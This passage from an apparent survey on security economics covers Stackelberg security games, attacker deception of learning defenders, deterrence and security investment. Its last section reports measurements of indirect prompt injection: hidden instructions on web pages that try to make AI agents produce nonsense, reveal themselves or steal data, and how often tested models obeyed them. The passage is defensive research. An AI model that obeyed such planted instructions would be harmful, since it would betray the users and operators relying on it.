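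These guarantees can take many attacks to become useful. With 10 targets and 3 types, and ignoring the unspecified constant factors, the first bound on average regret falls below 0.1 after about 100,000 attacks and the second after about 90 million. Few defenders would want to collect that much data, though the method may learn faster in practice.

*Learning in Auctions* (2015) improved the bounds. It points out that the algorithm of Balcan and colleagues takes exponential time, and gives one with average regret of at most 2√(k/T) for k attacker types, T attacks and payoffs between 0 and 1. With three types, that is at most 0.1 after 1,200 attacks. The new algorithm is fast only if the defender already has a fast way to find the best coverage against a known mix of types, and the general problem is NP-hard.

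The defender needs a list of possible attacker types. Balcan and colleagues proved that if any type is possible, there are games in which every learning method has a regret of at least T/2. In their proof, each attacker is harmless only if the defender's coverage of one target lies in a certain interval, and each new interval is one half of the last. The defender has to guess which half and is wrong half the time. In hindsight, a single coverage level lies in all the intervals and would have made every attacker harmless.

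### One number per attacker type

A classifier's possible inputs correspond to targets, and there may be millions of them. Roussillon and Loiseau's equilibrium defence needs only one number per attacker type, the utility G that the type gets under that defence. In the online version of their method, the defender learns these numbers directly.

In the app store example with one type of attacker, the method lowers G by a small step after each malicious app, which makes the defence stricter. After each legitimate app that the defence might have flagged because its reward is above G, the method raises G by c_fa/c_d = 2/4 of a step. The step for the t-th app is 1/√t, so the adjustments get smaller over time.

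At p = 0.2, malicious apps lower G by an average of 0.2 steps per app. When G is between 1 and 2, 30% of legitimate apps have a reward above G, and they raise G by an average of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 steps per app. This is less than 0.2, so G falls. When G is just below 1, all legitimate apps have a reward above G, and they raise it by an average of 0.4 steps, so G rises. G therefore settles around 1, the equilibrium value, although the store never estimates p or the mix of legitimate apps.

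Roussillon and Loiseau proved that regret under this method grows with √T and does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For the app store, their bound is about 9√T, or 0.09 units per app after 10,000 apps, compared with the 0.36 per app that the store loses at equilibrium. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible inputs. If the store used the same kind of algorithm to learn a separate detection probability for each one, the bound would exceed 500,000 × √T, which is useless for any realistic number of apps.

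The store still has to know what each attacker type gains and loses. The method learns how strict to be, not what attackers want.

### Attacks of varying intensity

Balcan and colleagues assume one attacker per round, who hits one target. But a botnet can hit more servers as it takes over more machines, and the number of snares that poachers set changes with the season. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows several attackers at once and lets their number, types and intensities (the number of targets each attacker hits in a round) change arbitrarily.

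In this model, the defender knows every type's payoffs but chooses the coverage before learning who will attack. If the defender sees each attacker's type and intensity after the round, regret grows with √T. The algorithm adds random noise to its record of past attackers before choosing the best coverage. Without noise, an adversary could predict the next coverage and send the attackers that coverage handles worst, and regret could grow in proportion to T.

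Regret also grows with √T if the defender sees only how many attacks hit each target. This improves on the T^(2/3) of Balcan and colleagues, whose defender learns about the types only in the rounds set aside for testing. Chen and colleagues showed that the payoffs of all the coverages worth considering are known combinations of the payoffs of a few basic ones, so the defender gets some information about every coverage from each round. They also proved that no method can do better than √T in general, even if the defender learns everything about the attackers after each round.

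### Imitating another type

All these bounds assume that each attacker picks the best target for that round. An attacker who expects to return may do better by imitating another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which rangers can patrol one of two areas. Catching a poacher is worth 1 to the rangers in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and they lose 1 if the poacher succeeds. A type A poacher gains 3 from success in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 in either. The two types are equally common, and a poacher of either type loses 1 when caught.

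Against type A, the rangers should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected gain of zero. Against type B, they should divide their time equally. If type A behaves like type B for long enough, the rangers learn to divide their time equally, and type A can then poach in area 1 for an expected gain of 1.

The rangers can prevent this by adjusting their response to what they learn. If the poacher seems to be type B, they patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B poacher then goes to area 2. A type A poacher imitating type B would have to go there too or reveal its type, and would lose 1/3 on average, so it no longer gains by pretending.

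| Situation | Rangers' payoff, type A | Rangers' payoff, type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody imitates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Type A imitates type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rangers adjust their response | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The rangers would also average 0 if they learned nothing and used the best single strategy for both types. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, proved a more general result for security games. If attackers can imitate any type, an optimal lie leads the defender to the maximin strategy, which does best against the most harmful attacker. The defender could have calculated that strategy without observing any attacks. If the strategy partly protects every target, the attacker can induce it by pretending to have payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's, as in a zero-sum game.

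A defender who is deceived in this way can still have low regret, because the bounds compare the defender with the best fixed strategy against the behaviour it observed, not against the attackers' true preferences. Rangers who divide their time equally are doing the best they can against the type B poachers they think they have seen, so the regret calculated from their records is zero.

The theorem ignores whatever attackers give up while the defender is learning, and assumes that they keep pretending afterwards. This is plausible for a criminal group that attacks the same bank for years, but a thief who expects to attack only once has no reason to give anything up to mislead the bank.

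*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies which outcome is best for an attacker, among those it could lead a learning defender to.

### Remedies for imitation

The rangers' remedy is an example of committing to a policy, which specifies a response to each type the defender might appear to face. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that even a useful approximation of the best policy is NP-hard to compute for Stackelberg games in general. Gan, Guo and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for security games with a finite list of types. It finds a policy that maximises the lowest ratio, across all types, of what the defender gets to what it would have got from a truthful attacker. This policy gives no type a reason to lie.

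When the list is infinite or unknown, they propose a simpler policy. The defender uses the coverage it has learned, which usually makes the apparent attacker indifferent between several targets. It then makes tiny changes to the coverage to steer the attacker towards one of these targets, chosen at random but favouring those where an attack would do less harm. A truthful attacker loses nothing because it is indifferent between these targets, but an imitator usually prefers one of them and can no longer count on attacking it.

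In simulated games with 100 random attacker types, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little. The losses were much larger when the list also included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. The optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have got from truthful attackers, and the simpler policy usually performed somewhere between the optimal policy and ignoring manipulation. Imitation is therefore most dangerous when the defender, like many security teams, considers it plausible that an attacker wants to do as much harm as possible.

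Another remedy is for the defender to learn slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who cares about the future, but less than about the present. If the defender reacts gradually to what it sees, a misleading action lowers the attacker's immediate payoff and brings little benefit later. The attacker then stays close to its best immediate response, and the defender uses a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors. However, the defender also reacts slowly to accurate evidence.

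### What the defender has to see

| Method | What the defender sees after each round | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | Attacker's type | √T |
| Balcan and colleagues | Target attacked | T^(2/3) |
| Roussillon and Loiseau | Whether the input was an attack, and the attacker's type | √T |
| Chen and colleagues | Every attacker's type and intensity | √T |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of attacks on each target | √T |

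In every row, the defender's observations include attacks that succeeded. This assumption is reasonable for an airport or a bank, since people notice explosions and customers complain about payments they didn't make. It is much less reasonable for a network intruder who copies files and leaves. The methods that rely on the attacker's type require even more, because the defender has to learn the type behind every attack, including those that succeeded.

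The second method of Balcan and colleagues only requires the defender to detect, in its test rounds, whether an attack occurred at one chosen target. They suggest this would suit wildlife protection, where patrols and drones can look for signs of poaching only in particular places. The defender must still be able to see an attack at the chosen target even if no guard stopped it.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem also covers players who see only imperfect signals of each other's actions. Hiding information may then be easier, and in the worst case the informed player's extra gain shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3) instead of 1/√T. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) found that with imperfect signals, the informed player can gain strictly more from a series of short-lived opponents than from one long-lived opponent. An attacker might have this advantage against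 a security team whose managers each care only about their own year in the job.

A defender who sees only the attacks it catches can underestimate how common attacks are. Suppose the app store uses its equilibrium defence, with detection probabilities of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and investigates every app it flags. Of the 200 malicious apps in every 1,000, it catches 20 of the second kind and 20 of the third. If it assumed these 40 were the only malicious apps, it would estimate p at 4% instead of 20%. The best defence for p = 4% is to flag nothing, so the store would switch off its detector and catch no more malicious apps.

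The store can correct part of this error by dividing the number of apps it catches by the detection probability, which gives the right totals of 80 and 40 for the second and third kinds. It cannot do this for the first kind, because it never flags those apps. It would have to inspect some of them at random to estimate how many are malicious. Inspecting 5% would cover 32 apps and find about four malicious ones.

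Even with perfect observation, a defender may meet too few attackers to learn from. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) note that a defender could update its beliefs after every encounter with a real adversary, but that getting enough encounters is nearly impossible in cybersecurity. They instead train their defender against simulated attackers, using an assumed probability for each type. Their method converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium of the simulated game, so how well the defence works against real attackers depends on how accurate the simulation's assumptions about them are.

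## When does the defence change the probability of attack?

In nearly all the models so far, the defender has to estimate the probability of attack, p, but can't change it. Attackers may choose a milder attack or imitate someone else, but they always attack. Real attackers can also give up. If a fraudster decides that a bank isn't worth the trouble because of its detector, the detector has lowered p without flagging anything.

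### The decision to attack

Suppose an attack that gets past the detector brings a prize, V, and that trying costs k whatever happens. This cost might be the price of a stolen card number or an evening's work. If the detection probability is d, the attacker wins V with probability 1 − d and loses c_d with probability d. An attack is therefore worthwhile if

V × (1 − d) − c_d × d > k

Solving for V gives the smallest prize that justifies an attack:

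V > (k + c_d × d) / (1 − d)

If 1,000 would-be attackers have prizes spread evenly between 0 and 10, with c_d = 4 and k = 1, then 900 of them attack when there is no detector. For increasing values of d, the table compares what happens with what a defender would predict by assuming the same 900 still attack.

| Detection probability d | Smallest prize worth an attack | Attackers | Attacks caught | Successful attacks | Successful attacks predicted with p fixed |
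|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 733 | 183 | 550 | 675 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| 0.6 | 8.5 | 150 | 90 | 60 | 360 |
| 0.65 | More than 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 315 |

A defender who treats the probability of attack, p, as fixed expects a detector with a detection rate of d = 0.5 to prevent 450 successful attacks. It prevents 700, because it catches 200 attacks and deters another 500.

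A manager could easily make the same mistake in hindsight by seeing 200 caught attacks in this detector's log and concluding that it prevented 200. Once d is above about 0.4, a better detector catches fewer attacks because it deters more attackers, and above about 0.64 the log is empty. If the manager took the empty log as proof that nobody wanted to attack and cancelled the detector, there would soon be 900 attackers.

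Each extra percentage point of detection also deters more attackers as d rises, from about 5 of the 1,000 when d is near 0 to about 20 when d is near 0.5. A trial of a weak detector may therefore provide little evidence of how well a strong one would deter attackers.

The benefit is smaller if the harm from each attack equals its prize, because the attackers with the least to gain drop out first. At d = 0.5, the number of successful attacks falls by 78%, but total harm falls by only 68%. Deterrence is also weaker when attackers keep the prize after detection, as the developers of malicious apps do in the earlier example. They then attack if V − c_d × d > k, and 700 of the 1,000 still attack at d = 0.5.

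All of this depends on what attackers believe about d. A secret detector catches people but deters nobody until word gets around.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

A fraudster who gives up on one target may choose another. Suppose the same 1,000 would-be attackers can defraud a bank through shop payments or online payments, for the same prize. With d = 0.25 for both, 733 attack. If they split evenly, 275 succeed in shops and 275 online.

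Suppose the bank now raises d to 0.5 in shops only. All 733 fraudsters go online, where 550 succeed, so the bank prevents no successful frauds. The usual calculation, which treats p as fixed, predicts that it would prevent 92. If the bank raises d to 0.5 for both kinds of payment, it prevents 350, but the same calculation predicts only 183. The calculation therefore overestimates the benefit of an improvement when attackers can avoid it, and underestimates the benefit when they can't.

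The result also depends on who owns the other target. If one company handled the shop payments and another handled the online payments, the first would shift 275 frauds to the second by raising d. The first company would be pleased with its new detector, but the total number of frauds would be the same.

Something similar happened when British banks replaced signatures with chip cards and PINs, as Böhme and Moore (2010) recount in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals cloned British cards and withdrew money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud by phone and internet, where nobody sees the card, rose much more than the banks had forecast. The banks had correctly predicted that losses from lost and stolen cards within Britain would fall, but they had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would switch to these other kinds of fraud.

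Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2006), in *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions*, compared attackers who can see how well each target is protected with attackers who cannot. Attackers who can see this, and can switch targets, put more effort into the weaker ones. Better protection then makes each attack on a target less likely to succeed and also reduces the effort attackers put into it. Nizovtsev and Cremonini found that a company that overlooks the change in effort will invest too little or spend its money in the wrong places.

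They also found that well-protected companies have more reason to reveal their security, while poorly protected ones prefer to hide it. Hiding it may not work for long if attackers learn to treat silence as a sign of weakness. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) later studied how well-protected targets can deter attackers by advertising their protection. Such advertising works best when other targets don't do the same.

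*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a game in which attackers hit only the least protected target. Defenders in this game spend more than is best for them as a group, because each tries to stay slightly better protected than the weakest.

### How much to spend when the threat is fixed

The best-known model of security spending leaves out both deterrence and displacement. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a company protecting a set of information, such as its customer list. Someone attacks with probability t, and an attack succeeds with probability v unless the company improves its security. A breach costs λ. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company can reduce v but not t, so they combine t and λ into L = t × λ. The expected loss without new security is v × L.

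If the company invests z, an attack succeeds with probability S(z, v), which falls as z rises, but more and more slowly. The company chooses z to maximise

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected losses.

Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of functions S, the best investment is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The bound is easiest to derive for the family S = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how productive security spending is. Here each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Let y be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. Setting the benefit of the last dollar to 1 gives

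best investment / expected loss = ln(y) / y

If the first dollar spent on security prevents less than a dollar of losses, the company should invest nothing. The best investment peaks at 1/e of the expected loss, when the first dollar prevents about $2.72. If the first dollar prevents $10, the best investment is only 23% of the expected loss, because such effective security quickly removes most of the risk.

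In this family, the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the company should invest only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that wants to sell a division. So many people know about the plan that keeping it even moderately secret would cost too much.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 1/e bound holds for other functions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all their conditions but for which the best investment is nearly 50% of the expected loss. Dropping the requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous brings the figure close to 100%. In those cases, every dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until no risk is left, so the company does best to remove most of it even at a high price. The bound also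 assumes no fixed costs, such as a minimum price for a new system.

Security spending may also raise the attacker's costs, an effect that Willemson mentions but the model leaves out. This corresponds to a higher k in the entry condition. At d = 0.25, raising k from 1 to 3 cuts the number of attackers from 733 to 467.

### When the threat responds to spending

A model with a fixed threat omits attackers' response to the defence. In one function from Gordon and Loeb's other family, S = v / (1 + z/100,000), an investment of $100,000 halves the chance that an attack succeeds. If attackers respond in proportion, halving their chance of success also halves the number of attacks, so the same investment cuts the expected loss to a quarter. The table shows the best investment with and without this response.

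| Expected loss without new security | Best investment, fixed threat | Best investment, attackers respond |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| $200,000 | $41,000 | $59,000 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $800,000 | $183,000 | $152,000 |

A company that treats the threat as fixed always undervalues its security here, but it doesn't always spend too little. Deterrence makes the first dollars more valuable and the later ones less valuable, because by then few attackers are left. When the expected loss is large, the company can therefore stop earlier. (The 1/e bound still holds in the last column, since the squared function that results also belongs to the family.)

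*Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compares two ways for a company to tune an intrusion detector. Decision theory treats the probability of attack as given, while game theory accounts for how hackers respond to the detector's settings. Game theory led to lower costs under most circumstances, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too lenient. Decision theory did as well or better when the two methods recommended similar settings.

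They point out that game theory needs the utilities of the people involved, which are hard to estimate, whereas decision theory needs only the attack probability, which is easier to obtain. But an attack probability measured under one defence setting may be wrong under another. In the entry example, a defender who counts 733 attackers at d = 0.25 and uses this number to plan for d = 0.5 will predict 367 successful attacks, when there will be 200.

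### Learning from last year's attacks

One remedy is to keep updating the estimate. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) studies a company that predicts hackers' effort from what it has seen in earlier rounds. The gap between the decision-theoretic and game-theoretic results shrinks over time. The way the company learns affects how fast the gap shrinks and how much the company loses in the meantime.

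To see how such learning might go, suppose the company in the last row of the table sets its security budget each year and always expects as many attacks as in the year before. In the first year it spends $183,000, and attacks fall by about two-thirds. Its managers decide that the danger has passed and cut the budget to $68,000. Attacks rise again, and the next two budgets are $118,000 and $92,000. Spending eventually settles at $100,000.

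This is a Nash equilibrium, but the company could lower its total cost by committing to spend more. When it spends $100,000 a year on security, security and breaches together cost it $300,000 a year. If it committed to spending $152,000 every year, the total would be about $278,000. The company does not learn to spend this much because each year it treats the number of attacks as given, and so ignores the attackers that extra spending would deter.

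Cavusoglu and colleagues found the same ranking. In their model, the company does best when it moves first, as in a Stackelberg game. It does less well when both sides move at the same time, but still better than when it uses decision theory, unless its estimate of the hackers' effort happens to be close to the truth. To benefit from moving first, a company has to make its investment visible and stick to it, even when a year with few attacks makes the spending hard to justify.

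### Waiting to see what gets attacked

A defender may know roughly how many attacks to expect but not where they will come. In Böhme and Moore's model, a system has 25 possible weak points, and the defender can pay to protect any of them. The attacker knows the exact cost of each attack and chooses the cheapest one left, if it is profitable. The defender has only an estimate of each cost.

In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack has an expected cost to the attacker of $15,000, and each subsequent one costs $1,000 more. If the defender's estimates are exact, it should install 11 defences, which block every attack costing up to $25,000. The remaining attacks are unprofitable, so nobody attacks.

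The table shows the return for static and dynamic defenders when the true costs differ from the estimates. The return is the net benefit as a percentage of security spending. A static defender chooses its defences once, while a dynamic defender can add more after each round.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Static: defences | Static: rounds with an attack | Static: return | Dynamic: initial defences | Dynamic: rounds with an attack | Dynamic: return |
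|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty, the static defender buys an extra defence as a precaution. The dynamic defender buys fewer at first and suffers more attacks, but still gets a better return because each attack reveals a weak point that the defender can then fix. With a lot of uncertainty, the static defender gives up on defence, since it would probably protect the wrong things. The dynamic defender still has a reason to start with a few defences and add others as needed.

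A company that suffers a breach through a known weakness may therefore have made a sensible decision, depending on how much one attack costs. Here a successful attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, which is an acceptable loss for learning where the next defence should go. Waiting for an attack makes no sense if it could destroy the whole asset or go unnoticed. Waiting also works less well against a patient attacker who would hide a weakness for later use, as the intruder did in the repeated game with two servers.

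Böhme and Moore add, however, that a dynamic defender with moderate uncertainty should buy more defences at the start if they require a large up-front investment. They also note that the model counts only the defender's own losses. An internet provider may be happy to wait until its network has a problem with infected computers, but the people who receive spam from those computers would probably have preferred it to act sooner.

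### Attacks that have to pay on average

Many weak points are never attacked. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm each year, although so many neglect basic precautions. Someone who attacks millions of people at once can't study each of them to find their weakest point. The usual account of security assumes an attacker who does look for that point, so the user has to protect everything. A mass attack has to make money on average, and many attacks that would work on some people would lose money overall.

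One of their examples is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Suppose it costs an attacker $1 to find out the name of each user's dog, one user in 200 has used it as a bank password, and each account yields $100. The attacker could get into 5,000 accounts by trying a million users, but would spend $1 million to steal $500,000. Someone attacking for profit would therefore not try it, and those 5,000 users would not be robbed this way despite their weak passwords.

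Under the entry condition, the attacker compares k with the average prize across all users, including those who yield nothing. Attackers therefore have a base-rate problem too. If they could easily tell which users had their dog's name as a password, they would attack only those users and make a large profit.

Users who change their passwords also protect those who don't. If one user in 50 had such a password, the attacker would gain an average of $2 per user and attack everyone. If enough people changed their passwords to bring the share down to one in 200, the attack would no longer pay, even against those who hadn't changed theirs. This is the opposite of displacement, where one bank's better security sent fraudsters to its neighbour. Which effect occurs depends on whether attackers can tell protected targets from unprotected ones before they spend any money.

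Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require work for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a talk by Herley, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million once everything is in place. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and must therefore choose victims worth much more than average. This works only if the attacker can see who is valuable and a few people hold most of the value. Wealth and fame are concentrated in this way, so targeted attackers ignore nearly everyone.

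This means that p can differ enormously between users with the same weakness, so an email provider might reasonably give a celebrity much stricter protection than a student with an equally bad password. It also means that p can change suddenly. If the cost of finding a dog's name fell from $1 to 40 cents, the attacker would make a profit of 10 cents per user and would have no reason to stop after a million users.

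### Attackers whom detection does not deter

The entry condition assumes that V is comparable to what the attacker stands to lose. For a spy or a committed activist, a successful attack may be worth far more than that, for reasons other than money. With V = 100 and the same costs as before, an attack is worthwhile until d exceeds 95%. Such attackers are also unlikely to switch targets, since a spy who wants one company's designs has little use for another's. A defender who faces only such attackers can treat p as fixed with little error.

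The investment models also work poorly for very large losses. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about average outcomes. Suppose a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a breach that would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the 1/e bound would limit spending to about $370,000 a year. But if the breach would bankrupt the company, its owners may sensibly spend much more. Such breaches are also too rare for the company to learn from experience how its spending affects them.

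Automation lowers the attacker's costs, which makes more targets worth attacking. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on how language models could change the economics of hacking. In the model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and writing a program to exploit it. If a victim is worth $10 and this work costs $50,000, the attack is profitable only against software with more than 5,000 potential victims. If a language model reduces the cost to $5,000, the threshold falls to 500. Thousands of little-used programs that nobody bothered to attack then become worth attacking. lucavauda calls the formula a toy model, and it does not measure how far costs have fallen.

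The effect on deterrence depends on which costs fall. In the entry example, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 raises the number of attackers at d = 0.5 from 400 to 580, and the defender can bring it back to 400 by raising d to 0.59. But if attackers also use disposable accounts and lose nothing when caught (c_d = 0), 980 of the 1,000 attack at d = 0.5, and 900 still attack at d = 0.9. They can also try repeatedly. If the detector catches each attempt independently with probability 0.9, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

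The detector then stops individual attempts but hardly affects how many people attack. To deter attackers, the defender has to restore a penalty for failure, for example by requiring a deposit or a verified identity for each account. With k still at 0.1, a deposit of 2 that the attacker forfeits when caught would reduce the number of attackers at d = 0.5 from 980 to 780. Legitimate users would also have to pay the deposit, and would lose it whenever the detector wrongly flagged them.

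## What is known about real attackers?

The attack rates, rewards and penalties in the app store and bank examples are invented. A real defender has to estimate p, s and the attacker's utility from evidence, and much of that evidence consists of lists of cases. A list proves that an attack happens, but to estimate how often, the defender also needs a denominator, such as the number of emails, web pages or companies that somebody checked.

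*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Nobody can use these counts to calculate p, the share of inputs that are attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks went unreported or how many inputs the systems handled.

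### Cheap evasion

Researchers usually study attacks that use a network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the input) to find the most damaging alteration. To see whether real attackers do this, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs for the 40 most commonly targeted domains, and 9,174 of those inputs got borderline scores and went to human analysts. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector.

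The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages had no logo. Phishers have used such simple methods for decades, and none of these methods requires gradients. However, one can't tell from a doctored image how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in the slides for a 2023 talk that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

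About 2% of the borderline pages that analysts checked showed signs of evasion, but this is not an estimate of s, the share of attackers who adapt, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have got a low score and no analyst would have seen it. An attacker who uses a simple method can still be adaptive, since someone who blurs a logo to get past a detector is responding to the defence. The study is better evidence that evasion takes little effort.

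Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam. Its system checks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious patterns of behaviour, and finally for forbidden content. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. The value of p therefore depends on the layer. If 10% of attempted posts were spam, and the first three layers stopped 99% of it without blocking anything else, p would be about 0.1% at the content classifier. The attackers would differ too, because most violations that reach this layer come from ordinary users who break the rules on a small scale.

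Their third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure what an attack costs, and by that measure the first team did best. But it had two people and finished on day 42, whereas the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The fourth team apparently automated its queries, which probably took little human effort. (Elapsed time is a rough measure as well, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.)

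The research literature provides little evidence about real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% ran their tests on images and 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none of those figures included the attacker's time.

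### What companies report

Surveys can give a rate of reported attacks, though per person surveyed rather than per input. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers then read those respondents' descriptions of what had happened.

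| Description | People |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or blank | 9 |

The five attacks were 3.6% of the sample. Three were evasion and two were poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. That count may be too high, because two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. But some of the nine unclear answers may have described real attacks, and if all nine did, the share would be 10%.

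The researchers recruited the 139 people through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit that protects models against attacks. Nine people declined because they knew too little about the subject, had never encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their work, so the survey may overstate how common attacks are. If the sample had been random, the true share for the five cases would probably lie between 1.5% and 8%. The survey also leaves p unknown, because a "yes" might refer to a single attack in ten years or to thousands a day.

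In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders can do with their systems. An attacker who adapts by trial and error needs to send inputs and see the results, which outsiders could do with 34.6% of the systems. Only 4.1% of the systems let outsiders both send inputs and inspect the model itself, as the strongest research attacks require.

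The table compares the number of queries the systems allow with the number that published evasion attacks need when the attacker can't see inside the model. Another 19.1% of practitioners did not answer.

| Queries allowed or needed | Systems that allow this many | Research papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
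| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of these systems, but this figure doesn't measure how many attackers attempt it. It also covers only the access that practitioners know about, and attackers can still practise on a similar model of their own.

### Hidden instructions on the web

The best recent data on how often attacks occur concern indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping a language model will read and obey them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases. They found 27,860 matches and discarded more than half, many of which were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages,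 or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million websites.

The researchers then added cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. These extra cases cannot be used to calculate how common such instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only machines that matched their search. They do help to show what the writers of the instructions wanted. Some instructions have more than one purpose, so the rows in this table overlap.

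| Purpose | Instructions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these writers are not criminals. In the sample of 1.2 billion addresses, the website's own operator had written 81% of the instructions, often to keep out programs that copy content. The operator would call this a defence, even though it is an attack from the point of view of the company whose AI agent reads the page.

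The value of p therefore depends on what the defender counts as an attack. If any hidden instruction counts, p is about 8 per million pages. If only attempted theft counts, p is less than 1 per 100 million, even if all ten pages came from the main sample. Under the rule for fixed attack distributions, this roughly thousandfold drop in p raises the threshold by the same factor, unless the defender also treats a missed theft as more harmful.

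Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to test whether 13 models would follow the instructions. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

All of these rates are for pages picked without regard to who reads them. AI agents don't browse at random, and an attacker targeting a company's hiring software will put the instruction in a job application. The search could also find only phrases that the researchers already knew or could derive from known ones. The fact that 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions suggests that most people copy existing wording, but searching for known phrases was likely to produce that result anyway.

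Google published a similar scan in 2026. It searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages for known phrases, used its own Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few, mostly crude, were meant to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

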